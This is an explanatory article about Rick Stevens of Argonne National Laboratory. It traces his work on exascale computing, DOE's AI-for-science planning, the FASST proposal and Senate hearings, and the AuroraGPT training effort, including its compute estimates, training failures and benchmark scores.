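# Rick Stevens on national laboratories, AI for science and frontier AI risk

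## Who Rick Stevens is and how the laboratories came to plan for AI

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist. He is a professor at the University of Chicago and an associate director of Argonne National Laboratory, outside the city, where he heads the directorate that covers computing, environmental research and the life sciences. He came to Argonne in 1982, worked on parallel computing (splitting one problem among many processors) and later helped plan the first American exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Since 2019 he has argued that the US Department of Energy (DOE) should build its own advanced AI for science and security, and that its laboratories should test other organisations' models. He now leads the model-building part of the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme that began in November 2025.

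### The department, the laboratory and the two posts

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as its energy policy. It funds 17 national laboratories. The government owns these research centres, and contractors, often universities, run them. The University of Chicago runs Argonne National Laboratory through a company, UChicago Argonne LLC. Argonne opened in 1946 to develop peaceful uses of nuclear power. By September 2024 it had a budget of $1.3 billion, 3,900 employees and more than 7,000 users of its research facilities, according to slides Argonne showed to a forum of supercomputer users.

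Both the weapons work and the civilian science need very large computers. The United States no longer explodes warheads underground to test them, so the laboratories use simulations that combine old test data, small experiments and theory to judge whether ageing weapons still work. Dona Crawford of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in May 2013 that computing had become the "integrating element" in this work. On the civilian side, DOE's Office of Science runs X-ray sources, neutron sources and computing centres for researchers across the country.

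At Argonne, Stevens runs one research directorate and answers to the laboratory's director. He can choose which research to support there, and he also leads projects himself. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick L Stevens* lists several, including a database of disease-causing microbes and a study of low-dose radiation and cancer. He has no authority over national programmes. DOE decides what to propose and Congress decides what to fund, but Stevens can advise both. *Rick Stevens*, a short biography from Argonne National Laboratory, accurately says that he "helps shape the national strategies in AI". His professorship brings him students and research but no further say over federal spending.

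### From parallel machines to exascale

In the second half of the 1980s Stevens managed Argonne's Advanced Computing Research Facility, where scientists tried out early parallel computers. He went on to direct the laboratory's Mathematics and Computer Science Division and, from 2000 to 2004, TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that joined supercomputers at several sites. By 2008, according to an earlier Argonne National Laboratory biography, *Rick Stevens*, he was leading the laboratory's push for petascale machines, which are a thousand times slower than exascale ones. They were housed at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which the laboratory founded in the mid-2000s and which is part of Stevens's directorate. His deputy, Michael Papka, directs the facility, and scientists from outside Argonne can apply for time on its computers.

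The campaign for exascale computing began in 2007 and set the pattern for the later one on AI. Stevens ran it with Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Thomas Zacharia of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They started with a white paper that set out a ten-year vision, and each of the three laboratories then hosted an open town hall. About 450 researchers from universities, laboratories and companies attended. *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* (Simon, Stevens and Zacharia, 2007) lists the eight questions the organizers asked participants. Five concerned the science: the state of the art, the main challenges, what was feasible in five to ten years, how to speed it up, and what would result. The other three concerned the scale of investment needed, the major risks, and what and who were missing.

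The Department of Energy's report *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* followed. It forecast that ordinary industry progress would bring exascale machines to market by about 2022, and that enough investment might bring that forward to 2017. Each machine would cost $100 million to $200 million, and a power draw below 20 megawatts was "perhaps achievable". More workshops followed, each on one scientific field, and by 2010 the department had a plan for delivery in 2018. A subcommittee of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee reviewed the idea and saw in it "the prospect of transformative progress". Several of its members worked at the laboratories, and in its *Exascale subcommittee report* it thanked Stevens for help with the biology.

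Then came the request for money. At the 2013 hearing Stevens said that the laboratories needed about $400 million a year on top of their existing funds. With it, a machine by 2020 was feasible, though he would not guarantee it. Without it the country would wait until about 2025, and China would probably get there first. He was frank about the engineering. A 10-petaflop computer of the day, scaled up to exascale, would have drawn nearly a gigawatt, so power consumption had to fall at least fiftyfold, a target that appears in insideHPC's *Rick Stevens Makes the Case for Exascale* (2013) beside a hundredfold improvement in memory and a thousandfold increase in the parallelism of the software. (A fiftieth of a gigawatt is the 20 megawatts of the 2007 report.)

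DOE got its exascale programme. The first exascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, arrived in 2022, and Argonne's Aurora, which Stevens had developed with Intel and Cray, reached exascale in tests in May 2024. The 2007 report had projected 2022 for business as usual and said investment could bring the date forward to 2017. Stevens was still asking for the money in 2013, so the dates don't show whether prompt funding would have brought exascale five years earlier. They do give a reason for some caution about later timetables from the same process.

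### Why simulation and AI share a machine

While the exascale computers were still on order, the laboratories began to describe them as AI machines too, partly because of the hardware. Training a neural network takes enormous amounts of simple arithmetic done in parallel, which is what these computers are for. In 2018 a team training a network on climate data passed an exaflop on Oak Ridge's Summit. Nichols, Stevens and Yelick reminded a meeting of this the next year in *AI for Science*. Summit was not an exascale computer by the usual measure, but the network reached that speed because AI can work with less precise numbers. A rating in "AI exaflops" counts operations at that lower precision. In the 2024 tests, Aurora reached 1.012 exaflops on the standard benchmark and 10.6 on the AI one.

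Stevens argues more broadly that simulations and trained models improve each other. A climate or fusion code may spend most of its running time on a few slow functions. Researchers can run the code many times, train a neural network on the inputs and outputs, and replace the slow function with the network, which they call a surrogate. *AI for Science*, a 2020 Argonne National Laboratory report that Stevens co-chaired, said surrogates could cut the time to a solution by multiple orders of magnitude. That would help with a problem Stevens had raised in 2013, that a simulation with a measure of confidence takes hundreds of times more computing than a single run. A fast surrogate makes the repeated runs practical. The report predicted that simulation and AI would merge within ten years (Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020).

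A surrogate model can fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and the 2020 report's contributors asked for better ways to validate these models and measure their uncertainty. Some scientific AI cannot run on a supercomputer. Electron microscopes and X-ray sources may need a response within 100 nanoseconds, so the model has to run on a chip beside the detector.

### Genomes as training data

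Stevens's work in biology gave him data to learn from. From the 2000s he worked on systems that turn raw DNA sequences into a form biologists can search. SEED is a database in which curators group genes that work together and trace each group across many genomes, so that a known gene in one organism helps identify related genes in others. RAST automates that work by marking the genes in a bacterial genome that a user submits and assigning them likely functions. PATRIC collected the genomes of disease-causing bacteria, with tools for comparing them, and is now part of the Bacterial and Viral Bioinformatics Resource Center, which Stevens leads. KBase, DOE's Systems Biology Knowledgebase, is an online workspace where researchers analyse genomes, model the chemistry of microbes and share each step.

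Large collections of labeled genomes in a common format are close to what machine learning needs. In October 2019, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick reported in *AI for Science Grand Challenges* that software predicted antibiotic resistance from a genome, without anyone growing the organism, as accurately as a laboratory could measure it.

CANDLE, the CANcer Distributed Learning Environment, took the same approach to tumours. Stevens led the project with funding from the Exascale Computing Project, DOE's programme for exascale software and applications. The software trains deep neural networks across a whole supercomputer, and its test problems included predicting how tumour cells respond to drugs and finding patterns in patient records. His later project, IMPROVE, builds a common framework for comparing deep-learning models of cancer.

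Stevens was one of 34 authors on the paper about GenSLMs, or genome-scale language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text or other data. In GenSLMs, each token is one of the 64 codons, the three-letter groups of DNA that specify the building blocks of proteins. Using codons lets the model register both DNA changes that alter the protein and those that don't, according to *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025). The team first trained the models on 110 million genes from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, supplied by the resource centre Stevens leads, and then on 1.5 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19. The models ranged from 25 million to 25 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

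They identified variants of concern accurately, and the work won a special Gordon Bell prize for COVID research, according to *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (2024). Recognising a dangerous variant from its sequence is easier than forecasting the next one, so the result does not show that the models could predict the pandemic's course. Other researchers trained one of the models further on 30,000 versions of a single gene to design new enzymes. By 2023, Stevens's plans had come to centre on foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

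### The same method, applied to AI

In February 2019 the president ordered federal agencies to prioritize AI research. That summer Stevens returned to the town hall format used for exascale computing in 2007, with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley as his co-chairs. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols (2019) said that the exascale town halls had led to more than ten workshops and then to a national programme, and that the laboratories now wanted ideas for "the next big thing".

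Four meetings ran from July to October 2019, at Argonne, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington. Each lasted about a day and a half. Participants spent half a day in groups on scientific fields and half a day on shared needs such as software, data and hardware. For each proposed breakthrough, they wrote down the problem, why it mattered, the kind of AI needed, how much data and computing it would take, and whether it was a three-, five- or ten-year goal. Writers condensed the results of the first three meetings into six-page summaries, and participants at the Washington meeting vetted them.

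The 2020 report has 16 chapters, and nearly all follow the five scientific questions of 2007, from the state of the art to the expected outcomes. The 2007 questions about the scale of investment, the major risks and who was missing have no headings of their own. In its *Final Draft of Report to the Committee* (September 2020), a subcommittee of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee recommended a ten-year AI programme with funding on the scale of the exascale effort. It argued that commercial AI would not be enough, because scientific data are often sparse and unlabelled, and because science needs models that are consistent with physical laws and give margins of error for their results.

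Within two years the laboratories were consulting again. In *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, Stevens, Carter and colleagues listed what had changed between 2019 and 2022. Language models and image generators had advanced rapidly, AI had predicted the folded shapes of a billion proteins and begun to write computer programs, and the first exascale machines were arriving. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, now sponsored the workshops jointly with the Office of Science, and the weapons laboratories Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia joined the three civilian ones in leading them.

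The report came out in 2023 as "AI for Science, Energy, and Security". It has six areas:

- predicting the properties of materials and molecules, and inverse design, in which a researcher names the property and the model proposes the structure
- autonomous discovery, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out
- surrogates for large simulations, such as sets of climate runs
- software engineering, including the translation of scientific code for new machines
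- prediction and control of complex systems such as reactors, power grids and particle accelerators
- foundation models and trustworthy AI for scientific knowledge, with uses such as forming hypotheses

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the summer's workshops, and by the time Stevens and his colleagues presented the plan, they thought sufficiently powerful foundation models might drive many of the uses in the report. They still saw limits in the models of the day, and quoted researchers in chemistry and physics who called GPT-4 "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to". But the new emphasis on foundation models made the 2020 argument harder to sustain, because the most capable ones came from companies.

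The number of people who took part in the consultation is a little unclear. The four meetings of 2019 had 1,309 registrations, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities, but someone who went to two meetings may have been counted twice. The 2022 workshops drew over 1,000 people, according to Business Wire's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*. In 2023, Stevens and his colleagues gave a figure of more than 1,300 researchers for the whole consultation, which is close to the number of registrations for 2019 alone.

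For the 2022 workshops, the organisers planned to invite scientists, mathematicians and AI developers from DOE's laboratories and from universities, plus a few representatives of industry, according to Argonne National Laboratory. These were largely the people who would do the work if Congress paid for it, and the organisers meant the resulting report to support "program planning, and investment priorities", according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Summer 2022 Workshop Series*. The participants' technical judgement may still be sound, since few outsiders know what a particle detector needs from a chip. But the 2019 template included the prompt "Why DOE?", and the format assigned nobody to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. On exascale, that challenge had come from Congress, when Daniel Lipinski, a representative from Illinois, warned at the 2013 hearing against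 pursuing the machines at the expense of DOE's other computing research.

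## The case for government-built scientific AI: the Senate testimony and FASST

On 7 September 2023 Stevens presented the results of the town halls to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, testified on the same panel and proposed FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology), the department's plan for a national AI programme. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, argued that AI would transform science, that commercial models would not meet DOE's needs, and that DOE was uniquely placed to build better ones. He said the work would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

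### The argument, premise by premise

Stevens put AI in the same class as electricity and computers. He cited surrogate models that had made some weather forecasts and calculations of molecular structure at least 100 times faster. He also said the laboratories had more than 10 billion lines of code to maintain and too few senior programmers to do it. Language models had become useful to scientists "maybe a decade earlier than we thought", he told the senators, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. These are good reasons to expect large gains in particular fields, but his forecast of a century's progress in ten years went well beyond them.

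Why not simply buy GPT-4? Stevens raised the question himself, and said researchers should use commercial systems wherever they were the best tool and openness was not a problem. But he thought they fell short in three ways:

- Data: DOE had "thousands of times more scientific data" than the largest models had trained on, from experiments and simulations in dozens of fields, and companies would never train deeply on it.
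- Reliability: people who run reactors or analyse experiments need accurate predictions, known training data and outputs they can check.
- Security: classified work, and research into the dangers of other people's models, requires powerful AI inside secure facilities.

The security argument supports having a powerful model on a protected computer, regardless of who trained it. Models that a laboratory builds itself can also be unreliable. Knowing the training data helps a laboratory trace an error, but in AIwire's *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, an interview from the following year, Stevens said that getting a model to judge whether its own answer is correct was still a huge area of research. He compared AI to a batter who hits many home runs but also strikes out a lot. The main remaining reason to train a model from scratch is the data, but a laboratory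 could also use its data to train an existing model further.

Stevens told the committee that DOE was "the only agency that can do this" because it had all the resources under one roof: exascale computers, experimental facilities and a very large scientific workforce. He expected companies and universities to be partners. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the committee, agreed. *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he wanted to build on DOE's programmes "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies". DOE probably did have the best claim of any federal agency, but it still lacked much of what the work required. The plan Stevens presented eight months later called for new computers, years of data preparation and about 2,000 more staff.

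The comparison with the Manhattan Project was about people and organisation as well as money, though Stevens did not estimate the cost. He wrote that leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a handful of models, and that even they needed months to train a model, months more to refine and test it, and months again to adapt it to particular uses.

In his spoken remarks, Stevens said the country should spend the next decade building the most powerful AI for science, energy and security, and that some might call the result "an artificial general intelligence for science or perhaps a super-intelligence for science". He did not define either term. He went less far on this point in his written testimony, where he described techniques that "push beyond human reasoning and learning capabilities" and AI systems as assistants and autonomous tools for researchers.

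### China, foreign students and the risks of a race

Stevens told the committee that the country that leads in AI for science will also lead in scientific discovery, and he made the same claim for energy. He cited estimates that China's public investment in AI was $2 billion to $9 billion a year and could reach $26 billion by 2026, but warned that hard numbers were difficult to obtain. Manchin compared the $26 billion with $3.3 billion a year from the US government. He described the Chinese figure only as "Chinese AI investments", so the two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending.

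A year later, at a hearing on FASST in September 2024, Manchin showed a chart of each country's share of high-quality research papers instead of its spending, because the US government did not trust China's spending figures. In AI, China had 37 percent and the United States 13 percent, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Papers are a poor guide to who has the best models, and in May 2024 Stevens had called the United States "the clear leader in commercial AI". He complained by then that the government invested too little in AI outside commerce and defence while three rival blocs competed: the western democracies and their friends, "semi-aligned" oil states, and China and Russia.

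Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming was more worried about theft. He said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals worked at the national laboratories, and he asked Stevens how the laboratories vetted people from countries of concern. Stevens described the background checks and defended the hiring. He said that more than 60 percent of computer science graduate students in the United States were born abroad, and that the workforce needed for advanced AI "will not function if we prohibit those students from participating". Turk added that over 90 percent of the top foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the country were still there five years later. These figures support Stevens's point about the supply of talent, but they don't measure the risk of espionage.

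Another objection concerns the race itself. If two governments each believe that the leader in AI will lead in everything else, both have a reason to cut testing short, and each can cite the other's progress as a reason to spend more. Stevens did not address this directly at the hearing. He came closest when Manchin asked how to put the cat back in the box. "There's no putting Pandora back in the box," he replied, and said the country had to get smarter about managing the risks. His written plan included research on AI safety and work towards international norms. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants AI to stop, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a crash programme would speed up the race. In May 2024 he also complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks "rather than exploiting advantage".

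### What FASST would have built

DOE announced FASST publicly in May 2024. Later that month Stevens gave the department's computing advisers what he called a "sketch of a plan", according to AIP's FYI's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), a report from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. The plan had four parts: data, computing, models and applications. Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, the slides for the talk, gave targets for each fiscal year:

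| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Data came first, because training depends on it. DOE's facilities hold hundreds of petabytes, but much of it is in forms no model can use, so staff would have to collect it, clean it and convert it into tokens. Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, about 67 times the 15 trillion he gave for GPT-4. He divided the total among 15 fields, from 3 trillion for computer science to 100 trillion each for cosmology, fusion, reactors, accelerators and manufacturing. The round numbers suggest that he was dividing up a target rather than counting existing data. The target is also far below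 the "thousands of times" in his testimony, perhaps because a petabyte of detector readings contains much less worth learning than a petabyte of text.

The models would have been specialists, and Stevens listed 11 of them, for subjects such as materials, particle physics, biology, the power grid and nuclear security. One, a "knowledge integration" model, would read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and manage exchanges among the other ten. Once the programme was running, DOE would train about ten models a year. About 100 people would develop and evaluate each one, so this work would occupy about half of the 2,000 new staff.

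Scientists would then adapt the models to hundreds or thousands of uses. Stevens advised developers to start immediately with openly available models and swap in better ones as they appeared. This advice is in tension with the case for building everything at home. He expected demand to grow well beyond the 20,000 users in his table, and told the advisers that some 200,000 researchers might eventually use the models every day.

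### How much computing a model needs

The computing targets follow from a rule of thumb in Stevens's slides. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two produce the model's prediction, and roughly four calculate how to adjust the parameter to improve the next one.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens × 1 pass = 6 × (10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

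A computer running at 10 AI exaflops performs 10^19 operations a second, so it would need 9 million seconds, or about 104 days, to perform 9 × 10^25 operations. Stevens rounded this to "10 EF for 100 days". The total is just below the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model to the government.

If Aurora did nothing but train such models for a year, at the AI speed it reached in its 2024 tests, it could finish three and most of a fourth. In practice it would finish fewer, because training rarely keeps a whole machine working at its rated speed. Stevens warned that FASST could "completely consume" both exascale computers that DOE's Office of Science runs for researchers, and wanted separate machines for it.

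The same rule shows why Stevens asked for so many AI exaflops. If DOE divided its 1,000 trillion tokens among ten models of a trillion parameters each, training all ten would take 6 × 10^27 operations, or 19 years at 10 AI exaflops. At 200 AI exaflops, the amount he wanted for training within a few years, it would take 347 days. He wanted another 200 at about ten sites to run the finished models. The computing he requested matches the planned data well, provided that the data arrive on time and that bigger models trained on more data keep improving.

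The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the passage. Stevens gave a fuller version in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, his slides for a September 2024 meeting of supercomputer users. It is 6N + 12LHQT operations per token, where N is the number of parameters and T is the length of the passage. The second term covers attention and grows with T. It hardly matters for short texts but could add a lot for a whole genome or a long run of sensor readings.

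### Power as the limit

Stevens wanted the final 1,000 AI exaflops to draw 100 megawatts. At that efficiency, a machine as fast as Aurora on AI work would use about one megawatt, compared with the 20 megawatts that exascale planners had hoped for in 2007. His testimony had proposed working with industry on AI hardware to improve performance per watt 100-fold over ten years.

In the AIwire interview, which appeared around the time of the talk, he spoke of machines "heading towards this 100,000 AI exaflop class". That is a hundred times the figure in his slides. Even at the efficiency he hoped for, such a machine would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. He may have meant a much later generation of computers, or the number may be a mistake.

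Better software could help. Stevens pointed to smaller models trained on higher-quality data, and to forms of attention whose computing needs grow more slowly as the text gets longer. He listed both under risk because they make capable models cheaper for everyone.

He also thought AI could save energy elsewhere. His favourite example was Stormer, a weather model that produces a ten-day forecast in a few minutes. Better forecasts help wind farms plan maintenance and grid operators match supply to demand. He did not estimate how much energy this would save. At the 2024 hearing, Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators that many people expected AI data centres to approach ten percent of US energy demand by 2030, and Manchin said new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

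### The money and the bill

DOE asked Congress for $455 million for AI projects in fiscal year 2025, 53 percent more than it had spent in 2023. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, called this "a starting point" in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* and thought the programme would need tens of billions over five years. Stevens gave no total in his May talk but said FASST would fit within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate group had just proposed for non-defence AI.

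Manchin and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the bill in July 2024. The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It would have required DOE to set up at least eight research centres at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and to hire at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the staff Stevens wanted. DOE published a roadmap the same month, promising the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems, but Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the plan depended on Congress for the money.

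At the September hearing, Manchin presented a letter of support from the chip and computer companies AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. He also asked whether the National Science Foundation was duplicating DOE's work. The three witnesses, Kaushik and one each from DOE and Oak Ridge, all said the agencies complemented each other. They said the foundation trains people and funds basic research, while DOE takes on large problems with large teams.

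On 19 November the Senate committee advanced a rewritten bill that kept the centres, the 500 researchers and a programme on AI risks, but its section on FASST no longer named a sum. The bill also added a counterintelligence review for visitors from countries such as China, which had been Barrasso's concern. *Department of Energy AI Act* (AIP's FYI, 2024) records no further action in the Senate. A similar House bill had cleared its committee in September but also went no further, according to *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (AIP's FYI, 2024). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. FASST never received its own funding, and the Genesis Mission replaced it after the change of administration.

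Critics outside the laboratories doubted FASST's design as well as its budget. Kaushik warned that a model trained on classified data could give an adversary "a single point of attack" for extracting that data. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, compared FASST with the exascale project in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024). Lockwood wrote that DOE had once laid the tracks for new computing technology, but in AI it was "having to jump on a train that is already moving".

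Some people inside the laboratories were coming to a similar view. In January 2025 Adolfy Hoisie of Brookhaven National Laboratory presented the old plan, with the $2.4 billion split into annual shares of $1 billion, $700 million, $500 million and $200 million. He then showed the same diagram with a question mark in place of each amount, and outlined a "FASST 2.0" that would begin by giving DOE scientists the best commercial models (Hoisie 2025, *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*). They would test these on hard scientific problems and use the results to decide where DOE should invest. Hoisie's plan would therefore check whether companies fell short, which Stevens's 2024 plan had assumed.

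### Did companies do "the lifting for science"?

In May 2024, Stevens told the advisers that the "private sector is not going to do the lifting for science." He said the laboratories had talked to the companies, which were interested but "can't afford to do it".

Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science count against his case, because they came from general models that companies built and paid for without waiting for DOE. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow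 (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, built on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found.

But a mathematical proof does not require experimental equipment, and a computer can check it. Stevens said the companies were reluctant because they lacked the resources to train consumer models on the enormous quantities of data from DOE's experiments and simulations. The 2026 results do not test that explanation, but they weaken the argument that it justifies a separate family of government models, because a general model that reasons this well may need much less specialised training to be useful in a laboratory. Comparing a commercial model with a DOE-trained one on the same problems, in fusion or materials for example, would settle the question by showing how much the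 extra data helps.

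## What has been built: the Trillion Parameter Consortium, AuroraGPT and the Genesis Mission

The laboratories began work on their own models before Congress considered FASST. Argonne helped found an international consortium for very large scientific models in 2023, and in March 2024 it started AuroraGPT, a project to train such models on its Aurora supercomputer. By August 2026, the largest AuroraGPT model to finish training had about 7 billion parameters. The Genesis Mission has since brought more money, and it depends on companies far more than Stevens's 2024 plan did.

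### A consortium for trillion-parameter models

In 2023 only the largest commercial AI models came close to a trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take months of dedicated time on an exascale computer, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and would need large teams from several institutions. Argonne, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Japan's RIKEN research institute therefore founded the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC).

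Stevens sits on the Trillion Parameter Consortium's executive committee with Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN and Mateo Valero of Barcelona. The committee sets policy and oversees membership. A planning team organises events and suggests working groups, and a technical steering group tries to keep those groups from duplicating work, according to BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025).

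The working groups share datasets, training methods and ways to measure a model's scientific skills, but members build their own models for their own purposes. Organisations that run nine of the world's ten fastest supercomputers belong to the consortium, but each decides who uses its machine, so membership doesn't pool their computing power.

The consortium grew from 150 participants to more than 1,400 in its first 18 months. By 2026 it had more than 100 member organisations and over 800 active participants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026). The later figure may be lower only because it counts active participants separately.

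The consortium's interests have changed more clearly than its size. At the founding, Stevens spoke of teams "beginning to develop frontier AI models for scientific use". The topics planned for the 2025 meeting in San Jose included whether to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one, and AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and use tools instead of answering a single question. For the 2026 meeting in Baltimore, Stevens's keynote was titled "Agentic Science and the Genesis Mission", and his Argonne colleague Ian Foster's talk was titled "Scaling from Parameters to Processes". The turn to agents makes the consortium's original goal less pressing, because an agent needs a capable model but the laboratory need not have trained it.

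### AuroraGPT: the data

Stevens leads AuroraGPT, with Foster as co-principal investigator. Its eight working groups cover the whole process from data to distribution, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*. Argonne planned to build a series of models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, using each to guide the design of the next. Early press coverage, such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, instead described a one-trillion-parameter "ScienceGPT".

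According to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025), the data group set out to combine general text and code with about 100 million scientific papers. Many papers exist only as PDFs, and software that reads equations accurately is slow. Stevens and others on the team wrote AdaParse, a program that estimates how difficult each document is and chooses a suitable parser. Another program, LSHBloom, removes duplicates, because a model that sees the same paper many times may memorise it.

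Experimental data had to be converted to text before a language model could use it, so the team had other language models write a description of each database record. Simple templates had produced so much repetition that a model would memorise the templates, and the models writing the descriptions tended to leave out some of the fields unless given explicit instructions.

But the longest AuroraGPT run used public collections prepared by other organisations. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first 7.06 trillion tokens came from two Allen Institute for AI collections and the rest was mathematics and code from Nvidia. The run's results therefore cannot show whether DOE's own data would give its models an advantage, as Stevens claims.

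### Training and its failures

The 7-billion-parameter model is an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 design, and Argonne trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, gave the state of the other runs in August 2026:

| Model | Tokens processed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, longest run | 7.77 trillion | Complete |
| 2B, newer software | 4.67 trillion | Complete |
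| 20B, on 512 nodes | 605 billion (13% of target) | Running |
| 20B, on 256 nodes | 159 billion (3% of target) | Running |
| 80B | Almost none | Failed after 14 steps |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest run took about 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (7.77 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^22 operations. That is about a thousandth of the 9 × 10^25 operations in Stevens's example of a trillion-parameter model.

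Aurora could do much more. Foreman (2025) reported in *AuroraGPT* that AERIS, an Argonne weather model, sustained about 10 exaflops on some 121,000 of the machine's processors in 2025. At that speed, Stevens's example would take 104 days. Many other scientists share the computer, and AuroraGPT's main runs have used 256 or 512 of its roughly 10,000 nodes.

Some of the delay came from errors that were hard to see. In one case the team stored the model's master copy in a 16-bit number format. Certain parameters started at exactly 1.0, where the format can only hold numbers about 0.008 apart. Each training step called for a change of about 0.000016, which the computer rounded to zero. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, kept falling because other parameters were still changing. But the model's score on a school science test stayed at the level of guessing for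 more than 17,000 steps. The team switched the master copy to 32 bits and now tests its models regularly during training.

The 80-billion-parameter model failed because calculations overflowed the same 16-bit format. One attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman's remedy was to raise the size of the training steps slowly and cap each update.

Hardware failures are routine too, and the team has automated recovery. One Friday evening in May 2026, a 512-node job stopped producing output without an error message. After 30 minutes, a monitoring program killed the job, swapped in a spare node and restarted training.

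### Scores and releases

The 20-billion-parameter model had reached about 69 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, after training on about 440 billion tokens. It had already overtaken the newer 2-billion-parameter runs, so the larger model learns more from each token.

Intel's researchers have gone further on the same computer with separate models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 75.4 percent on ARC-Easy and 47.3 percent on MMLU, a test of school, university and professional subjects on which guessing gives 25 percent. A similar model from the Allen Institute scored 76.5 and 50.5 percent, so Aurora can be used to train a model with ordinary scores for its size. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent on MMLU in 2023.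 Intel also trained a 220-billion-parameter model, but on only 100 billion tokens, to show that the software could handle a model that large.

After the initial training, the AuroraGPT team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on examples of instructions and good answers. The team also trained a version on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. These steps turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The team still wanted more conversations between scientists and models, because the public examples contain few.

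Argonne has released little. Its model card for one fine-tuned version lists a few training settings but no test scores, and showed 26 downloads in a month. Stevens has uploaded several variants himself, with similarly few downloads. The project's more useful results may be its software and the staff who now know how to train a model on Aurora. Both would help with a larger model, but neither is the scientific assistant that Stevens hoped would "distill knowledge across many domains", as quoted in insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025).

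### Using the companies' models

By September 2025, Argonne's own service offered its scientists about 30 models. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and the others included open models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese developer of Qwen. The service had answered more than 8.7 million requests by then.

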